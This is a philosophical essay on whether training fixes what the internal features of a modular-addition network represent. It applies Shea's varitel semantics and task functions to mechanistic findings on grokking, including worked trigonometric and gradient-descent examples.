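# Does training fix what arithmetic features represent? Task functions, modular addition and next-token prediction

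## What does a network trained to add contain, and why is it unclear what it represents?

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 12, nine plus five makes two. Machine-learning researchers often train small neural networks on it because the task is easy to state and the networks are small enough for people to work out in detail how they reach their answers. Some physical states are about things. For instance, a pattern of firing in a rat's hippocampus is about where the rat is. Philosophers of mind have long asked what determines the content of such a representation, that is, what it is about. Shea (2018) calls this the content question in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, and networks trained on modular addition raise it in an unusually clear form.

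The best-studied of these networks takes in two symbols from a set of p = 113 and outputs a third. In every training example, the third symbol is the sum of the first two, wrapped around at 113. By the end of training, the network answers correctly on nearly every pair, including thousands that were not among the examples. It contains a feature, meaning a pattern in its internal numbers that varies with some property of the input or output, and this feature tracks a + b mod 113. The feature takes very nearly the same value for 2 and 3 as for 60 and 58, because both pairs sum to 5 mod 113. That value corresponds to the sum, but also to one particular symbol in the output vocabulary and to membership in a list of 113 input pairs, so it is unclear which of these the feature represents. Someone who only wanted to predict the output could follow the network's multiplications from start to finish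 without treating the feature as a representation of anything.

The network receives each token, an entry in its fixed vocabulary, as a one-hot vector, which is a row of 113 numbers that are all zero except for a one at that token's position. Any two of these rows are equally far apart, so the row for 5 is no closer to the row for 6 than to the row for 90. People call the tokens "5" and "6", but the input identifies them only by their positions in the vocabulary, called token indices. Training changes the network's weights to lower the training objective, a quantity that falls as the network gives more probability to the right output token. Any order the tokens have inside the trained network therefore had to come from the pattern of right answers.

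### Vehicle, content and error

A vehicle is a physical or numerical state that represents something, such as ink on paper, a firing pattern or a vector of activations. What it represents is its content, and it can misrepresent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing along the street and sees it as a cat. The person's neural state is the vehicle, and the paper is its target. The state is mistaken because its content is *cat*, but it would have been correct if its content had been *cat or crumpled paper*.

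The concept of misrepresentation is useful for explaining failures. In one of Shea's examples, a man misses his train because he thought it was not yet eight o'clock. Similarly, suppose the inputs 60 and 58 put the adding network's feature into the state it normally takes for 6, and the network then outputs the wrong token. If the feature represents the sum, the network failed because it represented the sum incorrectly. If the feature has no content, the network computed a series of numbers that ended in the wrong output, but no intermediate step misrepresented anything.

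Correlation alone doesn't determine what a state represents. Any state correlates with many conditions, as Shea points out, and the strongest correlations are usually with other states inside the same system. A disjunction such as *eagle or crow* is always at least as probable as either half, so a rule that picks the best-correlated condition tends to pick contents too broad ever to be false. Causation doesn't determine what a state represents either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes up the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that a dog causes a brain state by way of reflected light and an image on the retina, and causation alone gives no reason to say that the state represents the dog rather than the light or the image.

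Philosophers call the result indeterminacy, meaning that the facts that should fix a feature's content are compatible with more than one candidate. Shea describes several versions of the problem, and all of them arise for the adding network. One is whether the feature represents something near, the one-hot rows that cause it, or something further away, the numbers that people use those rows for. Another is which property it represents, because the token that people label 5 is both a numeral and an entry at a certain place in a list. A third, the disjunction problem, is whether it represents the sum or the set of input pairs that produce it. Every sum has exactly 113 such ordered pairs, so "the inputs are 0 and 5, or 1 and 4, or…" is true whenever "the sum is 5" is true.

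A theory of content need not remove all of this indeterminacy. Shea expects simple systems to keep a fair amount of it, and sees no reason, for example, why a frog's fly-catching mechanism should distinguish *flying insect* from *flying nutritious object*. Systems with more interacting parts should have more determinate contents. For a small network, it is therefore fair to expect a theory to give reasons for excluding some of the rival contents, but it may be too much to expect it to exclude all but one.

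### How the network adds

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the method these networks learn with a slide rule. On a slide rule, numbers lie along a line and adding means sliding, whereas in the network each number is an angle and adding means turning. Sums wrap around automatically because a full turn returns to the same angle. The network adds in the following steps.

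1. **Placing.** Choose a whole number k, the frequency. The network's first weight matrix, the embedding, sends token a to the point (cos(2πka/p), sin(2πka/p)) on a circle, and sends token b to the corresponding point. The frequency is the number of times the points go round the circle as a runs through all p values.
2. **Combining.** The middle of the network puts the two angles together by the school identities for sums of angles:
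   cos(2πk(a+b)/p) = cos(2πka/p)·cos(2πkb/p) − sin(2πka/p)·sin(2πkb/p)
   sin(2πk(a+b)/p) = sin(2πka/p)·cos(2πkb/p) + cos(2πka/p)·sin(2πkb/p)
   These are the coordinates of the point for a + b on the same circle.
3. **Scoring.** Each possible answer c gets the score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), which equals cos(2πk(a+b)/p)·cos(2πkc/p) + sin(2πk(a+b)/p)·sin(2πkc/p). The parts that involve c are constants, so the last weight matrix only has to take a weighted sum of the two numbers from the step before. For prime p the score reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer and nowhere else.
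4. **Adding up.** The network runs several frequencies side by side and adds their scores. The token with the highest total is its answer.

When p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, ordinary addition gives 8, which wraps around to 1. With k = 1, one step on this circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. Their coordinates are (−0.901, 0.434) and (−0.223, −0.975). The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975), which is about 0.62. The second gives (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975), which is about 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) lies at 51.4 degrees, where 1 sits. The scores for all seven possible answers follow, first with one frequency and then with more.

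| Frequencies used | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 1, 2 | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| k = 1, 2, 3 | −0.50 | **3.00** | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but its lead over the neighbours 0 and 2 is only 0.38. A second frequency places different wrong answers close to the right one, so their high scores are partly cancelled and the lead grows to 1.60. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer gets the same low score. The extra frequencies matter far more when p is large. At p = 113, the right answer would lead its neighbours by only about 0.0015 with k = 1 alone.

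### The network that Nanda and colleagues took apart

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this method by reverse-engineering the weights of a trained network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network was a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in language models. An attention layer moves information between token positions, and a block of 512 neurons then processes the result. The input was a, b and an equals sign, and they read the answer from the network's output at the equals sign. They trained the network on about 3,830 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, making 40,000 passes over the data, and tested it on the rest.

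The network quickly fit its training pairs but at first did badly on unseen pairs. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and the purpose of the experiment was to explain it.

Nanda and colleagues found that the later parts of the network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The combined matrix from the 512 neurons to the 113 output scores had, in effect, only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. A multiple of cos(2πk(a+b)/113) or sin(2πk(a+b)/113), where k is the direction's frequency, accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in the neurons' activity along each direction. These ten directions are the features whose content is in dispute.

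The network's answers depend on these ten directions. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the activity along them, the loss fell by half, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. When they removed only the ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than assigning equal probability to all 113 answers (about 4.73). This is good evidence that the periodic pattern plays a causal role rather than being a by-product. It does not establish what the directions represent, because *the sum*, *the answer's index* and *one of these 113 pairs* all describe what they vary with, and deleting the directions removes all three at once.

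Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues also scored the network's output once with only the five key frequencies left in and once with those frequencies removed. They found three phases. During memorization, up to about pass 1,400, the network fits its training pairs without using the key frequencies. During circuit formation, from there to about 9,400, removing the key frequencies does more and more damage on the training pairs, although the ordinary training and test curves stay flat. The general method is forming while the memorized one is still in place. During cleanup, from 9,400 to 14,000, the total size of the weights drops sharply, the rest of the memorized solution disappears, and test performance rises rapidly. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and their networks did not grok without it or some other regularization.

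The middle phase poses a problem for any account of what the features represent. For about 8,000 passes, the network contains two ways of getting the same training answers, one that works for all pairs and one that works only for pairs it was trained on, and the balance between them shifts gradually. If the features represent sums at the end, there is no obvious pass at which they started to represent them.

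### What later work confirmed and what it corrected

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven earlier studies in which networks trained on modular addition arranged their tokens on a circle, and treats this as a robust regularity. The circles do not depend on one-hot inputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating model that receives its two numbers as pictures and still learns periodic features, which it combines using the same trigonometric identities.

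Later work corrected the account of where the sum appears in the network. After the 2023 experiment, Zhong and colleagues had distinguished two kinds of network. The attention layer of a "Clock" already outputs the angle of a + b, while that of a "Pizza" only adds the two points on the circle as vectors. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of trained networks, as well as trained models that Zhong and colleagues had released, and found that the supposed Clock has the same geometry as the Pizza. In both, the values entering the first layer of neurons form a flat disc, on which the pair (a, b) sits at the sum of its two vectors. Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side instead form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface that keeps the angles of a and b separate. A circle for a + b appears only in later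 layers and in the output scores.

Adding two arrows of equal length gives an arrow that points along the line halfway between them, with a length that depends on the angle between them. On the disc, the line on which a point lies therefore gives the sum, and its distance from the centre gives the difference between a and b. The pairs (2, 3) and (60, 58), for example, lie on the same line through the centre but at different places along it, so a state on the disc tracks the difference as well as the sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that the difference still leaves a trace at the output, where the scores in the disc networks form a ring with some thickness. This is consistent with the ten directions of 2023, which Nanda and colleagues measured after the neurons' computation. But "the feature that represents the sum" could refer to several states at different depths, and the early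 ones are poor candidates.

Single neurons are poor candidates too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that transformers and simpler networks without attention share one scheme, a loose version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number to a set of possibilities, and the two sets have only 10 in common. In the networks, a neuron of a given frequency responds to a set of answers that lie near one another on that frequency's circle, and combining several frequencies isolates one answer. The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of p. A single neuron's activity therefore fits a content like *the answer is somewhere in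 this set* better than it fits any particular sum.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give the fullest account of how such partial signals combine, for networks with a single hidden layer. Each neuron settles on one frequency, determined by its random starting weights. Its contribution to the scores is noisy, but the network reaches the right answer through something like a majority vote across neurons. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that the scores have a peak at a + b and false peaks, about half as high, at 2a and 2b. In the example of 3 and 5 with p = 7, the false peaks are at 6 and 3. They do no harm once the scores are large enough, but they are another way in which the internal quantities differ from a clean signal of the sum.

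In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained small networks without attention on addition mod 97. Their input weights followed square waves rather than the smooth ones found in earlier work, but this made little difference to how the networks added. Swaroop then corrupted up to 30% of the training answers. At the highest level of corruption, the trained networks got only 0.40% of unseen pairs right, which is below chance. When Swaroop replaced their weights with clean waves of the same frequencies and phases, accuracy rose to 95.8%. The same replacement also produced substantial accuracy in networks that had only just memorized their training pairs. In this setting, then, grokking looks like the sharpening of a method that was present early, and the boundary between the first two training phases described in 2023 is less sharp than it seemed.

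Two views of content that agree about every successful network disagree about whether the features in one of those failed networks represent sums. Someone who ties content to internal structure has some reason to say that they do, and that the rest of the network uses them badly. Someone who ties content to what a system reliably achieves should deny it, because this network achieves nothing that involves adding unseen pairs.

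*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains where the circles come from. Earlier mathematical treatments started by describing the weights in terms of frequencies, whereas this paper derives the frequencies from the statistics of the training examples. When one input goes up by one, the right answer moves along by one place, and waves are exactly the patterns that keep their shape under such shifts. Gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, therefore acts on each wave almost independently in the early stages and amplifies some of them. On this account, the features are circular because the table of right answers is cyclic.

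A network trained to multiply can also learn a cyclic form. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) kept the 2023 architecture and settings and changed only the task, to multiplication mod 113. With the numbers in their usual order, the learned embedding seems to mix every frequency. But each number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 mod 113, and when Nguyen reordered the numbers by exponent, four clean frequencies appeared, and 496 of the 512 neurons each followed a single one. Multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents, so the network multiplies by adding on circles, as the addition network does. Someone who had the weights but not the labels could not tell from the circles whether the tokens stood for numbers under multiplication mod 113 or under addition mod 112.

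### The rival contents

This is one of the best-understood mechanisms in neural networks, but two people who agree on every formula can still disagree about what the feature represents when it is in its state for 5. The candidates are as follows.

- **The sum.** The feature represents that a + b is 5 mod 113, which is a fact about numbers.
- **The index of the answer token.** It represents which symbol belongs in the output, the one at a certain position in the vocabulary. A richer variant has it represent a place in a ring-shaped pattern among tokens, still with no numbers involved. This content is mistaken in exactly the cases where the sum would be, so no tally of the network's errors can tell them apart.
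- **A list of input pairs.** It represents that the input was 0 and 5, or 1 and 4, or another pair on a list. If the list has all 113 pairs, this too is true and false together with the sum. If it has only the pairs from training, about 34 for each answer, then the feature is mistaken on every new pair, even when the network gets the answer right.
- **Something short of the sum.** It represents the two inputs separately, or a set of neighbouring answers. This is most plausible for early layers and single neurons.
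- **Nothing.** It is a link in a causal chain, and talk of representation is a convenience for the people studying it.

For networks trained on ordinary text, another possibility is that a feature that seems to track a sum represents only which tokens tend to follow which.

Shea's theory, varitel semantics, suggests a way to choose. It holds that a state has its content because some relation between the state and the world explains how the system performs its task functions. These are, roughly, outcomes that the system produces reliably and that evolution, learning or the system's own persistence has entrenched. Training seems to entrench outcomes. If it gives the network the function of outputting sums, then a feature's correlation with the sum may well explain the network's success, and the list of training pairs explains much less. If it gives the network only the function of producing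 the right token for each of some 3,830 pairs, the list is a much better candidate for the explanation. On this theory, then, what the feature represents depends on what task, if any, the training gave the network.

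## What is a task function in Shea's theory of content?

Shea wants to explain how states inside an animal or a machine come to be about things without assuming that some mind has already given them a meaning. He therefore needs a narrower notion of a task than the everyday one, in which a machine's task is whatever someone wants it to do. His full definition makes reliable production and entrenchment precise, and allows deliberate design instead of entrenchment.

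The theory covers what Shea calls subpersonal representations, such as the states that steer a reaching arm. It leaves out beliefs, desires and conscious states, which may get their content in some other way. It offers only sufficient conditions for having a certain content, so a state that fails them might still have content for another reason. Shea combines two kinds of relation between vehicles and the world with four sources of function to get eight such conditions. He does not claim that they all follow from a single formula.

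### Robustness and stabilization

Reaching for an object is a good example of robustness. If an experimenter moves the target during the reach, people correct the movement and still touch it, even when the shift happens during an eye movement and they do not notice it. People who put on goggles that shift everything 15 degrees to the left miss the target at first, but over a series of trials they learn to touch it again. Shea defines a robust outcome function of a system S as an output F that meets two conditions:

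1. S produces F in response to a range of different inputs.
2. S produces F in a range of different external conditions that are relevant to F.

An output can be a movement, an action or a consequence of an action, such as winning £50 on a game of pool. When assessing the range of inputs, Shea treats 20°C and 19.5°C as the same input, since a mechanism that responds at one will probably respond at the other. A rise in light level that triggered the same response would be a different input. External conditions are relevant only if they affect whether the outcome comes about, so the alignment of the planets normally doesn't count. A ball that shakes all the time will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but this is not a robust outcome function because the shaking is not a response to anything. A system needs only one method of producing the outcome, so a plant can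 qualify if it gets seeds into gaps in the forest just by scattering them in every direction, at a time of year that depends on several cues.

Stabilization concerns why the system has the disposition in the first place. Shea starts from the philosopher Larry Wright's proposal of 1973 that a thing has a function when it is there because of what it does. Taken alone, this is too generous. A small rock may keep its place on a river bed by holding up a larger one, and a leaking gas hose may go on leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it. Shea therefore replaces Wright's general formula with a list. An output F is a stabilized function of S if at least one of the following has systematically stabilized it:

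1. **Evolution.** Producing F contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems like S.
2. **Learning.** Producing F contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce F.
3. **Persistence.** S is an organism, and producing F contributed directly to its survival.

When a macaque reaches for a grape and picks it up, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to entrench the habit, but only getting the grape does so directly. A behaviour that brings a reward through a freak accident gets no function from it, because the behaviour and the reward are not systematically connected.

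These clauses all concern the past. Shea rejects defining functions by future benefits, partly because almost any output would be beneficial in some circumstances, and partly because a benefit that has not happened yet cannot explain why the system acts now. The relevant past can be very recent. If a child learns to clap because a parent smiles, the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, whether or not evolution contributed. Learning can even create a function that harms the learner, as when a rat learns to press a lever that stimulates the reward centres of its brain. The learning clause matters most for neural networks, which are not organisms and do not ordinarily descend from reproducing ancestors.

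A task function is then a robust outcome function that is also either a stabilized function or something that a person intentionally designed the system to produce. Shea includes design because people can build things that no feedback would stabilize, such as a robot that reaches a power source from many starting points and uses the energy to blow itself up. But a designer's intentions are already about something, so design cannot explain where content originally comes from. Shea mostly leaves design aside.

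Shea requires both robustness and a stabilizing history, mainly because the two occur together in nature for a reason. Systems that produce an outcome robustly usually do so because of selection or learning, and an effective way to do it is to have internal states that keep track of the relevant parts of the world. The history then explains why the system produces the outcome, and the internal states explain how. Without a history, there would be no basis for calling one robust outcome a success and another a failure, and Shea accepts that a system assembled by pure chance would at first represent nothing. If the system were not robust, mentioning distant things would add little to an explanation of its behaviour. For example, a rifle's firing pin moves whenever the trigger does, and a mechanical account of the trigger, pin and primer already captures every pattern in its behaviour. Robustness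 and stabilization both come in degrees, so representations explain more in some systems than in others.

### A vehicle that finds its power source

Shea uses an imaginary vehicle to show how content follows from a task function. The vehicle runs along a line on a workbench and stops at a point T, where there is a power source. Four internal quantities control it.

| Quantity | How the vehicle sets it | What it correlates with |
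|---|---|---|
| r | From a detector | The vehicle's position |
| t | Fixed after a successful recharge | The location of the power source |
| δ | t − r | The distance to the power source |
| a | Calculated from δ | The vehicle's velocity |

Suppose T is 10 units along the line. When the vehicle is at 4, r is 4, t is 10 and δ is 6, so the wheels drive it forward. As it moves, r rises and δ shrinks, until the vehicle stops at 10. If someone pushes it past T, δ becomes negative and the vehicle comes back. Reaching T is therefore a modestly robust outcome.

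Learning provides the stabilization. At first t changes at random, so the vehicle heads for one place after another. When it happens to stop at the power source and recharge, t stops changing, and the vehicle returns to that place from then on. Shea also considers a version in which recharging only keeps the vehicle running. Strictly, that version does not fit his definition, because the persistence clause applies only to organisms.

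Now suppose a fault makes r read 3 units too high. The vehicle stops at 7, where r is 10 and δ is 0. Stopping there is a failure because the vehicle's task is to reach T, and it happened because r misrepresented the vehicle's position. When the vehicle does reach T, it does so partly because r and δ are correct. Shea takes this pattern, in which correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure, to be characteristic of explanations that use content.

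### Which correlations give content?

The quantity r also correlates with other things, such as the activity of the detector that drives it. If light falls on the workbench from one end, r correlates with brightness too. Shea builds a definition in stages to explain why r represents position and not brightness.

A state F of a vehicle carries correlational information about a condition G in the world if F changes the probability of G, so that P(G | F) ≠ P(G). The information is exploitable if F raises the probability of G throughout some region, or lowers it throughout, for a single underlying reason. Someone who gets ill from eating meat of a certain shade of green may start to avoid leaves of that shade. If the leaves happen to be toxic, that person is right only by luck, because the colour has one cause in meat and another in leaves. By contrast, someone who has learned from a few trees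 that the number of rings matches a tree's age in years can correctly date a tree with 42 rings without having seen one before, because the same process produced the rings in every case.

Unmediated explanatory information, or UE information, is the exploitable correlational information carried by a system's components that plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The explanation shows that the components implement an algorithm, and it accounts for how the outcomes became stabilized, how the system produces them robustly, or both. On Shea's theory, a component represents a condition if it carries UE information about that condition.

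A correlation plays a mediated role if it helps explain the behaviour only together with a further correlation. For example, the correlation between r and brightness helps explain how the vehicle reaches T only because brightness varies with position, whereas the correlation between r and position needs no further correlation. The requirement of an algorithm also constrains content, because if we treated both r and δ as noisy signals of the distance to the power source, subtracting r from t to get δ would make no sense. Even then, t could represent either the location of a power source or the location of something worth reaching, and Shea expects some indeterminacy of this kind in simple systems.

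Shea also offers a practical test. We assign a candidate correlation to each component, then consider how strengthening or weakening one correlation, with everything else fixed, would change the system's chance of achieving its task functions. The correlation that would raise this chance most if strengthened, and lower it most if weakened, is a good candidate for UE information. For example, if r matched the vehicle's position 100% of the time instead of 95%, the vehicle would reach T more often. A tighter match with brightness would help less, because brightness is an imperfect guide to position.

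Shea warns that this evidential test is fallible. If a backup mechanism keeps performance up when a correlation weakens, no correlation passes. Some artificial conditions pass too easily. For example, success would be very likely if r correlated with *the vehicle is here and there is no noise anywhere in it*. He therefore restricts the test to natural properties and objects. Even then, passing is only evidence of content, because a state gets its content from its role in the causal explanation.

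### Place cells and structural correspondence

A map is useful because distances on paper match distances on the ground. Shea calls this a structural correspondence. A relation V among vehicles corresponds to a relation H among things in the world if some function f maps the vehicles to the things so that V(v₁, v₂) holds exactly when H(f(v₁), f(v₂)) holds. Such functions are far too easy to find. For example, under some mapping, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India.

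Shea therefore calls a correspondence exploitable only if the system's processing is systematically sensitive to V, and H and the things it relates are significant for the system's task functions. An exploitable correspondence is a UE structural correspondence if it also plays an unmediated role in explaining, through an algorithm, how the system performs those functions. If so, the fact that V holds between two vehicles represents that H holds between the two corresponding things.

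His main example is the place cells in the rat's hippocampus. Each cell fires when the rat is in a particular spot, which is only a correlation. But cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate one another, and before a rat sets off, its place cells often fire in the order of the route it is about to take. If the rat chooses its route by picking the shortest sequence, it is using co-activation between cells as a proxy for nearness between places. On Shea's theory, co-activation then represents nearness.

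In his replies to critics, Shea conceded that there was not yet conclusive evidence that these sequences guide the rat's choices. He also agreed with the philosopher Elisabeth Camp that co-activation would not represent nearness if the rat only kept a list of pairs of connected places. Relations between honeybee dances match relations between directions of nectar, but a bee does not compare one dance with another before it flies off, so those relations represent nothing. Likewise, a network's arrangement of its tokens in a circle represents something only if later processing uses that arrangement.

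### ALCOVE, a trained network

Shea works through one artificial neural network in detail, ALCOVE, which Kruschke published in 1992 as a model of how people sort things into categories. Its input nodes respond to features of an object, such as size and brightness. Each node in the hidden layer between input and output comes to respond to one object, or exemplar. The output nodes give the object's category. Shea supposes that someone has trained the network to put objects of category A in box A and objects of category B in box B.

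Shea argues that sorting is a task function because training replaces configurations of weights that tend to produce wrong answers and stabilizes those that produce right ones. He argues this briefly, without discussing the conditions for robustness here or asking whether the function comes from the learning clause or from the intentions of the people who trained the network. Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, does not distinguish these two sources, and describes what a deep network has learned to do as the tasks that people designed it to perform.

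What does a hidden node represent? When the node for exemplar 1 is active, each of the following becomes more probable:

1. The input nodes are active in a certain pattern.
2. The object has the visual features *abc*, which are characteristic of exemplar 1.
3. The object is exemplar 1.
4. The object has the visual features *xyz*, which are characteristic of category A.
5. The object belongs to category A.
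6. The object will end up in box A.

The correlations run from strongest to weakest, except that the last two are equally strong. As usual, the strongest is with other states inside the system. Shea chooses *the object is exemplar 1* as the hidden node's content. With that content, the network's processing makes sense as a method of sorting that goes from an object's features to which object it is, and then to its category. If the hidden node represented *category A*, the hidden and output layers would both represent the category, and the explanation would leave out a step that the network uses. Shea also judges that the cluster of features *abc* would give a less explanatory set of correlations, but says little about why.

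The evidential test gives clear results for the input and output layers, because performance depends most on how well the input nodes track features and how well the output nodes track categories. It does not decide whether the hidden layer represents exemplars or categories. If the network mistakes one member of category A for another, the object still goes in box A, so a better match with the exemplar and a better match with the category would improve sorting by the same amount. Shea chooses between them by asking which assignment of contents better explains how the network performs its task.

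The task in this example is to sort objects into categories, but the hidden nodes represent individual objects. On Shea's theory, content depends on both the task and how a system performs it, so two networks could have the same task function but different contents in their hidden layers. By the same reasoning, if a network did modular addition with a separate hidden node for every pair of inputs, those nodes would represent the pairs.

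ALCOVE's exemplar nodes did not track exemplars before training. This is a problem for an earlier theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske, on which learning lets an internal state that already correlates with something useful control behaviour. Shea drops this requirement and points out that, when people train an artificial network, the correlations can develop while its behaviour is still being tuned. So the fact that the adding network's features form slowly does not prevent them from having content.

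ALCOVE is unusual because it uses a single node for each object. Shea holds that the vehicles in deep networks in general are patterns of activation across a whole layer. The ten directions that Nanda and colleagues found in the adding network are vehicles of this kind.

### Objections to the reliance on explanation and success

The choice of content for ALCOVE's hidden nodes depends on which algorithm explains more, so it matters whether that is an objective question. Frances Egan argues in *Content is pragmatic* (2020) that it is not, and that Shea gets determinate contents only by appealing to pragmatic considerations. A system has many objective causal relations to its surroundings, and on Egan's view the explainer's interests make some of them count as unmediated.

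Shea is a realist about causal explanation, meaning he holds that the dependence relations these explanations describe exist whether or not anyone is interested in them. People's interests may determine whether they explain something in terms of content, but not what the content is. If he is wrong about this, he says, every science that gives causal explanations has the same problem. In a reply to Egan, Shea takes a rat that sets off from a location L and finds food. One of its place cells correlates both with being at L and with being where there is a black dot on the floor. Being at L helps cause the rat to get the food, and the dot does not, whatever anyone wants to explain.

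This answer works well for conditions that themselves help to bring about the reward, but steps in the middle of a computation are harder to handle. For these, Shea requires that, just as the internal states jointly produce a later state, the conditions in the world they correlate with jointly make a later condition more probable. This demanding causal requirement seems to favour *exemplar 1* over *category A* for ALCOVE's hidden node, because different hidden nodes respond to different objects in the same category. But *the object is exemplar 1* and *the object has exemplar 1's features* both seem to meet the requirement, and Shea's preference between them still depends on a judgement about which is more explanatory, so Egan's objection retains some force.

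Egan also holds that cognitive science does not strictly need content in its explanations. The neuroscientist John Krakauer raised a related worry that Shea's conditions apply to systems too simple to need representations. Shea replied that a system can have representations even if we can explain its behavior without mentioning them. Similarly, someone can explain why there are more dark moths in a forest of dark trees by talking only about predators, but natural selection is still happening there. If Shea is right, the adding network's features could still represent sums even though its multiplications are enough to predict its outputs.

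Robert Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, objects to Shea's emphasis on success. In his view, cognitive scientists try to explain why people's behaviour departs from what chance would predict, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. For example, they want to know why one patient has delusions of grandeur and another believes that he is dead, or why someone who has briefly seen the word "stamp" becomes more likely to write "lamp" in a list of furniture. Rupert proposes to treat the past correlation between an internal state and a feature of the world as one statistical variable among others, and to ask how much of the variation in behaviour it accounts for.

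Shea answered that calling something a success in his sense does not praise it. Stabbing someone in the heart can be a success, and a correct representation of where the heart is can explain it. He regards delusions as cases where misrepresentation explains failure, and says that scientists explain priming effects by properties of the vehicles, not by their content. More importantly, he argues that scientists in every field study how things vary together, so a theory built only on covariation would leave out what is special about representation. The adding network supports this point, because no measure of covariation could rank the sum above the index of the answer token.

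Rupert's doubts apply more strongly to brains than to small networks. He describes the brain as noisy and imprecise, with shifting groups of regions that compute many functions at once and interfere with one another. He doubts that such a system has many definite tasks for its states to serve. A network trained only on modular addition is a much easier case for Shea, because each training example has exactly one right answer.

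## Does gradient descent give a network task functions?

Shea accepts several kinds of history as stabilizing an outcome, but only learning could apply to the adding network. The network has a task function that doesn't just come from its designers' intentions only if gradient descent counts as learning in Shea's sense and the network produces right answers robustly.

### One step of training

For each pair of inputs, the network gives every possible answer c a score s(c). A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

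p(c) = exp(s(c)) / [sum of exp(s(j)) over all answers j]

The usual training objective for this task, which He and colleagues also use, is the cross-entropy loss. For a single training pair it is

L = −log p(right answer)

This is zero when the right answer has probability 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The total loss averages L over the training pairs. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights, with a constant α that sets its strength:

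total loss = average L + (α/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

At each step, gradient descent changes every weight w by this rule, where η is the learning rate:

w ← w − η × (slope of the total loss with respect to w)

The slope of L with respect to an answer's score is that answer's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other answer. Suppose there are three possible answers with equal starting scores, and the right one is 2. To keep the arithmetic short, let training adjust the scores directly, with a learning rate of 0.3 and no weight decay.

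| Answer | Score before | Probability before | Target | Probability minus target | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.1 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.1 | 0.30 |
| 2 (right) | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | −0.67 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

The loss falls from 1.10 to 0.91. At the next step the slope for the right answer is 0.40 − 1 = −0.60, so its score rises by 0.18 instead of 0.2. The steps keep shrinking as the probability of the right answer approaches 1. In a real network the scores depend on many layers of weights, and backpropagation uses the chain rule to convert the slopes for the three scores into a slope for each weight.

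### Does a right answer have to come first?

In this example, the network had no preferred answer before the step. The target came with the training pair, and the slope describes how the loss would change if the scores were slightly different. Even if the network had confidently answered 0 every time, training would still have raised the score of 2. So a network can acquire a stable disposition to give the right answer without ever having given it, and therefore without that answer ever having had any consequences.

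This objection is serious because Shea's learning clause explains a disposition by the effects of past outputs. Read literally, the clause excludes the step in the table.

Shea intends the clause more loosely. He points out that an outcome close to the target can also be reinforcing, as when an animal adjusts its behaviour to get more juice. Learning can also work through the bad effects of missing the target. In one standard experiment, a rat has to swim until it finds a submerged platform, and it learns to find the platform because not finding it is unpleasant. In a note to the definition, Shea says that the learning clause covers both cases.

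The allowance for nearby outcomes fits gradient descent only loosely. A probability of 0.33 on the right answer is in some sense a near miss, but training changes the network less as its output gets closer to the target. The right answer's score rose by 0.2 from a probability of 0.33, but it would have risen by only 0.03 from 0.9 and 0.003 from 0.99. The shortfall drives the change, and it is much more like the rat's unpleasant swim. Because the shortfall depends on the network's own output, past outputs do have consequences that shape the network's later dispositions, even though those consequences are not rewards for success.

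People adapting to shifted goggles, Shea's main example of learning, improve in much the same way. They don't have to hit the target by luck before they can improve, because the motor system can use the size and direction of a miss to adjust. Probability minus target is also an error with a size and a direction. A definition that excluded gradient descent because it learns from errors would also have difficulty including adaptation to the goggles.

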